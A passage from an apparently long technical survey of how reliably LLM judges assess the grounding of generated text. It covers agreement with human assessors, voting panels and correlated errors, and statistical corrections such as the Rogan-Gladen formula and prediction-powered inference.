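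The third person also seems to have been lenient. They rated half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, while the assessors had rated 47% as unsupported and GPT-4o had rated about half as partially supported. Lenient readers tend to side with the more lenient of two graders, so the third person's agreement with GPT-4o may partly reflect a looser standard rather than GPT-4o's better reading. Llama 3.1 405B graded the same disputes and agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly (a kappa of 0.60 on the pairs originally graded from scratch), but this adds little evidence because two LLMs may share the same habits.

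### TREC 2025 and the Auto-Judge benchmark

In 2025 the judge was GPT-OSS 120B, and the comparison covered 17 questions. Upadhyay and colleagues call it a reliable surrogate for manual evaluation of whole runs. Their published scores support this even among the top runs, where relevance judges had trouble. Among the ten runs with the highest weighted precision according to NIST's assessors, GPT-OSS reversed the order of only 2 of the 45 pairs, for a tau of 0.91. Over the top 20, tau was 0.79. The ensemble of relevance judges in the same year reached only 0.51 on its top ten.

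The likely reason is that human scores for the ten best-grounded runs ranged from 0.84 down to 0.61, while the best retrieval runs had almost equal scores. A judge needs less precision to order runs that differ this much. GPT-OSS could still misplace individual runs badly. The assessors gave lg_nt_q4d12l3_c a score of 0.49 and the model gave it 0.80, which moved it from 21st place to 6th. The model scored each of the assessors' top 25 runs higher than the assessors did, by 4 to 31 percentage points.

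A high support score also doesn't guarantee a good answer. The run that both the assessors and GPT-OSS ranked first for support covered only 6% of the essential facts, the lowest share among the 20 runs people checked by hand.

The Auto-Judge benchmark contains a second test of support judges, but its reference scores come from another LLM. Farzi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B decide whether each cited document supports its sentence, using a prompt with eight worked examples. They compared the resulting ranking with the official scores of RAGTIME, the TREC 2025 report-writing task, which Auto-ARGUE produced using the same prompt with Llama 3.3 70B. Tau between the two rankings was 0.47 for the share of supported sentences and 0.45 for the share of supported citations.

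These numbers measure how well one LLM judge reproduces another, not how well it matches human judgments. Farzi and colleagues attribute the differences to the change of Llama version and to a different way of combining the verdicts. If so, two details that few readers would check reversed the ranking of about 27% of the pairs of systems.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five judges on grounding datasets covering summaries, answers to questions and other generated text. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo and three trained verifiers from the MiniCheck family. The two best, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and GPT-4 Turbo, had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, at 77.4% and 76.2%.

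However, the judges often flagged different claims. Their overlap, defined as for relevance assessors, was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. A developer who reads a system's flagged errors to decide what to fix could therefore reach different conclusions with each judge.

Balanced accuracy hides another difference. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and flagged 53% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. Suppose both judges check 1,000 claims, 200 of them unsupported, and MiniCheck's figures are exactly the reverse:

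| | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 106 of 200 | 136 of 200 |
| Supported claims flagged by mistake | 256 of 800 | 376 of 800 |
| Reported error rate | 36% | 51% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 60.5% |

The true rate in this example is 20%. Both judges have the same balanced accuracy, but their reported rates are 15 points apart.

Real datasets show the same problem. On summaries of media interviews, all five judges had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the large MiniCheck underestimated the error rate of every system, while the two small MiniChecks overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's worst estimate was 13 points too low when errors were counted by claim and 30 points too low under the all-or-nothing rule, because one missed error can make a faulty summary count as clean. On another dataset, RAGTruth, the judges consistently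 overestimated the error rates.

Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on the eight datasets with enough systems to do so. They counted a judge as wrong about a pair if it found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs and the large MiniCheck about 20%. The rankings seem better than these error rates suggest, because no judge ever put one system significantly ahead of another when the human labels showed a significant difference in the other direction. With at most six systems per dataset and few examples of each, most pairs were too close for the human labels to separate.

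Godbole and Jia also found that the judges relied heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their phrases from the source, and they tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased heavily. A judge might therefore miss the error in a sentence that copies the old travel page word for word but changes "five" to "four".

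Second, judges that can only read a source in pieces may reject claims whose evidence is spread across several pieces. When Godbole and Jia made the large MiniCheck read long documents in chunks of 500 tokens, it accepted 6% fewer claims on average. Most of the drop came from claims whose wording matched text in separate chunks.

These results assume that the human labels are right, which is doubtful because Seo and colleagues corrected similar benchmarks. Mislabelled claims could explain part of the measured error, but not why two judges flag such different claims from the same set.

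### How much annotated examples help

Zero-shot judges, which get instructions but no examples, do noticeably worse on hard cases. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Vectara, which runs a public hallucination leaderboard, measured the balanced accuracy of such judges on four sets of summaries. These are the results with the prompt from the FACTS benchmark:

| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
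|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 83% | 76% | 66% |
| o3-mini | 82% | 80% | 69% | 69% |

FaithJudge's annotated examples raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 79.5% with GPT-4o and 84.0% with o3-mini. At 84.0%, o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained an unwanted hallucination (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). More examples mainly helped the judge find hallucinations, and the share of consistent summaries it passed stayed high.

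The 84% excludes the 151 summaries whose worst fault was questionable or benign. If these count as hallucinations, as they would for a strict grounding judge, o3-mini caught 72% of hallucinations and its balanced accuracy falls to about 79%, which is still much better than the zero-shot judges.

The examples also improved the ranking of the ten systems that wrote the summaries. When all types of hallucination are counted, FaithJudge reversed 6 of the 45 pairs in the human ranking (a tau of 0.73). Vectara's older leaderboard, which uses a small trained verifier, reversed 16 (a tau of 0.29).

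### Ten judges reading the same evidence

When a fact-checking system is wrong, it may have failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) isolated the second problem by giving ten open-weight models the same passages for 293 claims. The claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and from AVeriTeC, which uses real-world claims. Each model judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The table shows the accuracy of six of the ten models. The last column shows how many of the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" ended as "not enough information".

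| Judge | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80% | 74% | 72% | 17 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 84% | 74% | 66% | 28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85% | 78% | 60% | 43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80% | 80% | 60% | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82% | 73% | 48% | 40 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72% | 60% | 53% | 82 |

No judge was best on all three sets. On AVeriTeC, answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%, and only two of the ten judges did better. Larger models were not consistently better, since the smallest Qwen model left the fewest claims undecided. That model may have had an advantage, because Pavlíček and colleagues used these claims while developing their system, which runs on it. On summaries, Zhang and colleagues found a bigger difference between a larger and a smaller model. Qwen3 32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending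 on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%.

The accuracy figures understate how well the judges would do at plain grounding. The evidence refutes 131 of the 215 claims, and a grounding judge should reject both refuted and unproven claims, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. The scores also count unusable replies as errors, including 22 from DeepSeek-R1. They also reflect software rules that changed a verdict to "not enough information" when the judge's own assessment of the passages didn't support it. Across all ten judges, these rules removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones.

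The rules revealed that eight of the ten judges contradicted their own reading of the passages at least once. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity, but according to the evidence, it honours those contributions. Qwen 3.5 9B correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but then gave the verdict "supported". In 19 of the 27 cases of such contradictions, the reading was right and the verdict was wrong, so a program that compares the two could correct some of the wrong verdicts.

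Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the shared passages were enough to decide each claim, so some of the undecided verdicts may have been justified. In a separate run with Qwen 3.5 9B, they traced the annotated evidence and found that it was complete for 33 of 34 undecided claims. The software rules had overturned the judge's verdict in 18 of these, and the judge had returned an undecided verdict in the other 15. Several of those 15 are debatable. For example, the judge did not count a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. Since a film can be both, this looks more like a stricter standard of proof than a misreading.

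### When the judge already knows the answer

A judge's own knowledge can lead it to pass a true but unsupported sentence, like the one about Africa's highest mountain, or to reject a false but supported one, like the one about Kenya. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors knowledge-driven failures and examines them in judges that grade answers to questions.

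FaithJudge's results are consistent with the first kind. With o3-mini, it passed 60% of the summaries with benign hallucinations (the 50 mentioned earlier), but only 19% of those with an unwanted hallucination. World knowledge could explain this, but so could the annotated examples in the prompt, which showed the judge which hallucinations people considered benign and may have led it to pass them.

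Testing for the second kind requires sources that the judge has reason to disbelieve. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used such data to study models that write texts. To choose a judge, the researchers labelled samples balanced by factuality. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human labels, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though the researchers had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek. However, Claude Opus 5 was too expensive for the full study. An overall agreement score doesn't show whether any of these judges did worse on the false sources, which a developer would need to know before using one on outdated or fictional documents.

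### Judges from late 2026

Newer models have since replaced most of the judges in these studies, and the tests of newer judges are small. *EJAI* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-6 Astra on 185 claims from an assistant that discusses the environmental effects of data centres. Four researchers working in pairs gave the claims 370 labels, 35 of which were "unsupported". The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures, assuming that the agreement rates cover all 370 labels.

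| Judge | Claims flagged | Agreement with human labels | Human "unsupported" labels matched | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% | 6 of 35 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% | 15 of 35 | 0.27 |
| The other human rater | 9.5% | 88.6% | 14 of 35 | 0.34 |

*EJAI* treats a judge as reliable if it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. GPT-4o meets this standard and GPT-6 Astra doesn't. But a judge that passed every claim without reading it would have agreed with 335 of the 370 labels (90.5%), more than either model did. Of the claims that people flagged, GPT-6 Astra caught more than twice as many as GPT-4o, and about as many as a second person did. It also flagged more of the claims that people had passed. Those flags could be false alarms or faults that the raters missed, and *EJAI* reports both judges' scores without choosing between them.

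*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average groundedness score was 1.67 and the human average was 1.63. But the judge and the humans disagreed about many individual answers, and weighted kappa was only 0.40.

Newer systems may also be harder to judge, because false alarms make up a larger share of flags when real errors are rare. On FaithBench, 92% of the summaries that o3-mini flagged were faulty, leaving out the questionable and benign cases, but about two thirds of the summaries were faulty to begin with. If a better system made errors in only 5% of its summaries and o3-mini were as accurate as before, then out of 1,000 summaries o3-mini would flag 41 of the 50 faulty ones and about 126 sound ones. The reported hallucination rate would be 17% instead of 5%, and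 three out of four flags would be wrong.

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in texts generated from structured data. The two judges, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, flagged the same outputs when the errors were real, but their false alarms differed. They still ranked the systems similarly, but GLM was more lenient about faithfulness, so the researchers don't compare the two judges' absolute scores.

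## Do repeated runs or panels of judges give more reliable verdicts?

Developers who don't trust a single verdict often run the judge several times, or let several models vote. Repeated runs remove only random errors, and a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, so most panels gain little over their best member. A few studies have found real improvements, however.

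### Consistent but wrong

A grounding judge that relies on its own knowledge will probably pass the sentence about Africa's highest mountain every time. The judge would then appear perfectly reliable in a test that only compares its verdicts with each other.

*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result for relevance labels in a 2024 challenge. NIST entered one method, running on Llama 3 8B, three times to test whether its results were reproducible. The kappas with the human labels were 0.1877, 0.1874 and 0.1880, so the method was very consistent but agreed poorly with people.

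Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for this pattern in about 541,000 judgments in which 21 judges chose the better of two answers. For 16 of the judges, the researchers repeated the test three to five times at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. They also showed each pair in both orders. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. The table shows three of the judges. The first two columns of figures come from MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and the last from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

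| Judge | Agreement with itself | Position bias | Kappa with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.84 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study, but it had the strongest position bias and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench.

None of the three benchmarks in the study tests relevance or grounding. JudgeBench comes closest because its labels are based on correctness rather than human preference, but its judges have no source to check. A judge that grades one passage at a time can't favour a passage for its position in a pair, but it can be just as consistently too generous. The small relevance judges in Yu and colleagues' study often changed their choice between two passages when the order changed.

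Passing a simple sanity check doesn't show that a judge is reliable either. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 32B pairs of identical answers, and with a strict prompt it never preferred one copy over the other in 102 tries. When one answer was better, it picked that answer only 59% of the time.

### What changes between runs, and between judges

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same verdict every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but cut GPT-4.1 mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

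These flips matter most for close calls, and they often average out. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts, but the same models stayed at the top of its ranking in all ten runs. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less stable, and about half of their pairs of runs had different models in the top three or top five.

Changing the judge affected the verdicts more than rerunning the same judge. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models with an expected winner in each. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the expected model won in every run for 12 pairs, but it won under every judge for only 8. Reruns therefore show how much of a difference could be noise within one judge, but not whether another judge would agree.

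A bigger or newer judge is not always better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a clear gain, both when Qwen3 grew from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference, and no judge was best on all four datasets.

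The dataset closest to grounding has 200 answers to technical questions, which people graded on a three-level scale. Qwen3's verdicts matched the human grade 60% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters and 53% at 32 billion. With so few examples, this drop could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that the larger model judged these answers better.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the others no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

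0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote is right 89.6% of the time. But if the judges always made their mistakes on the same items, it would be right only 80% of the time, however many judges there were.

Real judges fall between these extremes. If each judge's error has variance v and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, the average of k judges has variance

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

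An average of n independent judges would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.6, five judges are worth about 1.5 independent judges (5 / 3.4), and adding more judges could never raise that above about 1.7 (1 / 0.6).

This formula describes the noise in an average, not how often a vote is right. For votes, Yang and colleagues use a model in which some items are easy and others hard for every judge. Each item has its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judges' accuracy and s = 1/r − 1. The table applies the model to judges that are right 80% of the time.

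| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 81.5% |

Repeated votes from one model are even more alike than this. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Their model predicted the accuracy of these juries to within 2 percentage points. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points. (The close fit is partly built in, because they estimated the correlation from the same votes.)

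Their example of a small gain is Qwen3 1.7B, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Both figures are worse than chance on a two-way choice. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, so the rise is probably noise.

Voting reinforces the most common verdict, even when it is wrong. In the FaithBench test described earlier, o3-mini passed 60% of the summaries whose worst fault was a benign hallucination. If five independent judges each had a 60% chance of passing such a summary, their majority would pass it 68% of the time, so a strict evaluation would do better with one judge.

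### Different models, similar mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models from different companies make independent errors. The study used nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on items from three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge chooses among the three entailment labels described earlier, which is close to judging grounding. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. The majority human label counts as correct.

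| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Independent judges the panel is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

Comparing the panel with the best judge slightly understates the panel's usefulness, because nobody can identify the best judge without human labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was a better choice there than a judge picked at random.

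Judges from different companies did not make much more independent errors than judges from the same company. The highest error correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

Hossain and colleagues found the same problem in newer models, on a task where judges choose the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the panel equivalent to 1.4 judges with independent errors. The three judges had an average accuracy of 92%, and their majority vote reached 93.3%. On a safety dataset, the majority vote was less accurate than the average judge, at 68% compared with 71%.

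A more independent panel can be less accurate. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of the three leading models.

Shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues built a panel of ten judges from five open models with two prompts each, drew samples of 100 comparisons, and tested whether one set of responses was better. They got a significant result in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each comparison once.

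Some panels beat all their members. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that labels products for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed each of the 21 combinations. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which a pool of three models agreed with expert marks better than its best member did, by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa.

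*JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) combined three small models, each with a different prompt, to judge relevance. The best kappa with human labels rose from 0.245 for a single member to 0.262 for the panel, and the best tau from 0.944 to 0.961. These gains are small, and the two panel figures come from different ways of breaking ties. It's also unclear which models were on the panel, because the scores for its Gemma 7B member match those of one of NIST's Llama 3 8B runs to four decimal places.

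Panels of judges have had mixed results in hallucination detection. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found that panels were more stable than single models, but none beat the best single model. Tamber and colleagues' panels of FaithJudge judges also didn't beat the best single judge. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a confidence-based cascade of several low-cost judges improved accuracy. A panel can also dilute self-preference, because usually only one member is judging its own answers.

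### When every judge accepts a false claim

Judges can agree and all be wrong in the same way. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Even so, researchers often treat agreement as a sign of quality. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, cites high agreement among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as support for its majority verdicts.

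Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested whether judges make the same mistakes when they have no source and must decide from memory whether a claim is true. They took true claims based on Wikipedia and made false versions by changing a number or a name. The judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. All three accepted the same 15.9% of claims with a false number, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. (This counts only false claims that GPT-4o could detect, to leave out the hardest ones.) For false names, the rate was 3.1%, 18 times the expected rate.

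When the same judges received a trusted reference text with each claim, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. The table compares four ways of using such references for the claims about numbers.

| When the judges get a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 43% | 58% |
| Only when they disagree | 20% | 76% |
| Only when the majority accepts the claim | 0% | 58% |
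| Always | 0% | 100% |

Many systems trigger a closer check only when judges disagree, so they miss false claims that every judge accepts. This is why 20% of false claims still get through.

These references made the task easy, because each false claim was a small edit that its reference directly contradicted. The researchers therefore also tested the judges on 190 false scientific claims they hadn't written themselves. Without sources, all three of the smaller judges accepted 10 of these claims, and a panel of larger models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21. With the full abstract of the relevant paper, the smaller judges unanimously accepted none, though their errors were still slightly correlated.

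References can also make the panel's verdicts worse. The panel accepted about 1% of self-contradictory claims without references and 14% with them. The reference may have drawn the judges' attention away from the claim's own logic, though Zhou and Lin didn't test why. When a weak search engine supplied the references for the scientific claims, the panel accepted 2% of false claims instead of 21%, but also only about half as many true ones.

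A grounding judge always has a source, so it should avoid most errors that come from memory alone. But it can misread the source the same way other judges do. Kohli's judges had all the text they needed for MNLI, and their errors were still strongly correlated.

### What a human panel adds

People share mistakes too, but less often. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is biased towards people, because the majority human label is treated as correct even when most people misread the item.

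Disagreement within a human panel is also informative. Suppose 98 of 100 people say that the travel page supports "five to nine days", and 55 say that it supports "about a week". A majority vote labels both as supported and hides that the second is debatable. A developer who keeps the vote shares can score the two sentences differently, as Demeester and colleagues do for relevance, or send the second back for rewording.

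Disagreement between LLM judges is a poor substitute for disagreement between people. On MNLI, the correlation between the two was only 0.30. Disagreement between the judges does help indicate when a verdict is wrong, since the panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when it wasn't. But a split may mean only that some models are worse at the task, and models may all agree on a question that divides people.

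*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with the majority vote of annotators overstates its agreement with an individual annotator. In the paper's test of whether OpenAI's o3 could judge matches between images and captions, o3 had a kappa of 0.57 to 0.61 with each of three annotators, while the annotators had 0.64 to 0.68 with each other.

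## How can human judgment correct or guide an automated judge?

A sample of human labels can reveal a mistake that all the LLM judges make, which adding more judges won't do. The sample shows how often a judge wrongly passes or wrongly fails an answer, and those error rates can be used to remove the average effect of the mistakes from the reported rate. People can also guide the judge by writing down what a good answer must contain before grading begins.

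### Correcting a reported rate

A judge's flags are a mixture of real faults and sound items that it flagged by mistake. If r is the true fault rate, then

flagged rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of a chatbot's sentences as unsupported:

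true rate = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.80 = 3.75%

The raw figure is more than twice the true one. Out of 10,000 sentences, 375 are unsupported, and the judge flags 319 of them. It also flags 481 of the 9,625 supported sentences, so only about 40% of its 800 flags are right. The formula corrects the rate but not the individual verdicts. Someone still has to read the flagged sentences to find the ones that are actually unsupported, and that won't catch the 56 unsupported sentences the judge missed.

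With these error rates, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 25% of sentences are unsupported and too low when more are. It also can't fall below 5% on average, however good the chatbot gets, because the judge flags 5% of supported sentences. If the judge flagged only 4% of all sentences, the formula would give an impossible rate of −1.25%. A result like this can occur by chance or because the judge's real specificity is higher than 0.95.

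The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the accuracy of the sensitivity and specificity estimates. If the specificity of 0.95 comes from 200 sentences that people labelled as supported, its standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. Each point of error in the specificity moves the corrected rate by (1 − 0.0375) / 0.80, or 1.2 points. The standard error from this source alone is therefore about 1.9 points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.1% to 7.4%.

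Sensitivity matters much less here because so few sentences are unsupported. Estimating it from 200 unsupported sentences would add an error of only about 0.1 points. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the human labels unequally. In this example, their rule would assign about 350 of 400 labels to supported sentences and 50 to unsupported ones. But finding 50 unsupported sentences is hard when they make up only 3.75% of the total, and taking them from the sentences the judge flagged would make its sensitivity look perfect.

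### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's overall rate without using sensitivity or specificity. The judge grades every item, people label a random sample of them, and the judge's rate is adjusted by the average difference between the human and automatic labels on that sample.

Suppose the judge flags 8% of all sentences as unsupported, and people label a random 400. In this sample, the judge flagged 36 sentences (9%) and people found 18 unsupported (4.5%). The human rate is 4.5 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected rate is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5%. The human labels alone would have given 4.5%. The corrected rate is lower because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all sentences.

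The method's main assumption is that the labelled sentences are a random sample of the sentences whose fault rate it estimates. Like the correction formula, it treats the human labels as correct, so it reproduces any errors in them. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't make it systematically too high or too low.

A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much to rely on the judge:

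estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate in the sample)

The original method sets λ to 1. PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. If the judge's flags are unrelated to the real faults, that λ is close to 0, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

The table shows the standard errors these methods would have with 400 randomly chosen human labels. It uses the sensitivity and specificity from the example and assumes that the judge has also graded a very large number of unlabelled sentences.

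| Method | True fault rate 3.75% | True fault rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the human labels, no judge | 0.95 points | 2.3 points |
| Correction formula | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 0.8 points | 1.35 points |

When faults are rare, the correction formula and the original version of prediction-powered inference are both less precise than ignoring the judge and counting the human labels. With PPI++, 400 human labels give about the same precision as 580 without a judge. When 30% of sentences are unsupported, the same 400 labels give about the same precision as 1,150.

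Lee and colleagues calculated when their formula beats human labels alone, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of items. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the formula does better when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 90%, the range narrows to between 17% and 83%, and if both are below about 85%, the formula never does better. They also measured seven judges against users' votes on Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for the formula to help, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between chatbots, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

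The formula removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons, the corrected win rates of six older chatbots were close to the human ones on average. But the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate similar systems.

### Error rates that don't carry over

Developers will want to reuse the labels from one version of a chatbot for the next, but they can't do this with prediction-powered inference if the fault rate has changed. Suppose 30% of the old version's sentences were unsupported and the judge flagged 29%, so the method adds 1 point to the judge's rate. If the judge flags 8% of the new version's sentences when only 3.75% are unsupported, adding that point gives 9%. The correction formula still gives 3.75%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it.

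However, the formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, and they may not be. Godbole and Jia found that judges tend to reject supported claims that paraphrase the source heavily. If the new version paraphrases more, the judge's specificity might fall from 0.95 to 0.92. The judge would then flag 10.9% of its sentences, and the formula, still using 0.95, would give 7.4% instead of 3.75%.

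Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether it led to the right answer. On biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but most methods gave a different picture:

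| Method, with Mistral Large as the judge | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, error rates from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

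Using Qwen's error rates for both models made the result worse than no correction. When two systems share the same error rates, the formula divides the gap between their raw scores by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J was about 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers, so the formula multiplied the misleading raw gap by around 2.6. With separate error rates, the estimate no longer confidently favoured the wrong model, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, and dividing by such a small number made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, possibly because of an unlucky human-labelled sample, which it relies on mostly when the judge is weak.

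Both judges in the study rejected 25% of Gemma's correct biology answers, so the cause may be how Gemma presented its reasoning. The task also differs from grounding, because the judges had no source to check the answers against. But the arithmetic applies to any judge whose errors depend on which system it is grading.

The safest approach is to label a random sample of every system's answers and use PPI++. If that costs too much, Fiedler recommends at least checking J for each system before sharing error rates between them. Shared error rates can still mislead when the difference in J is small. On mathematics questions, Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, and the difference in Mistral Large's J was not statistically significant. The formula with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

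A published rate should therefore come with the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, the number of human labels behind them, and an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those labels. If J is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method that gives the most favourable result.

### When several labels are defensible

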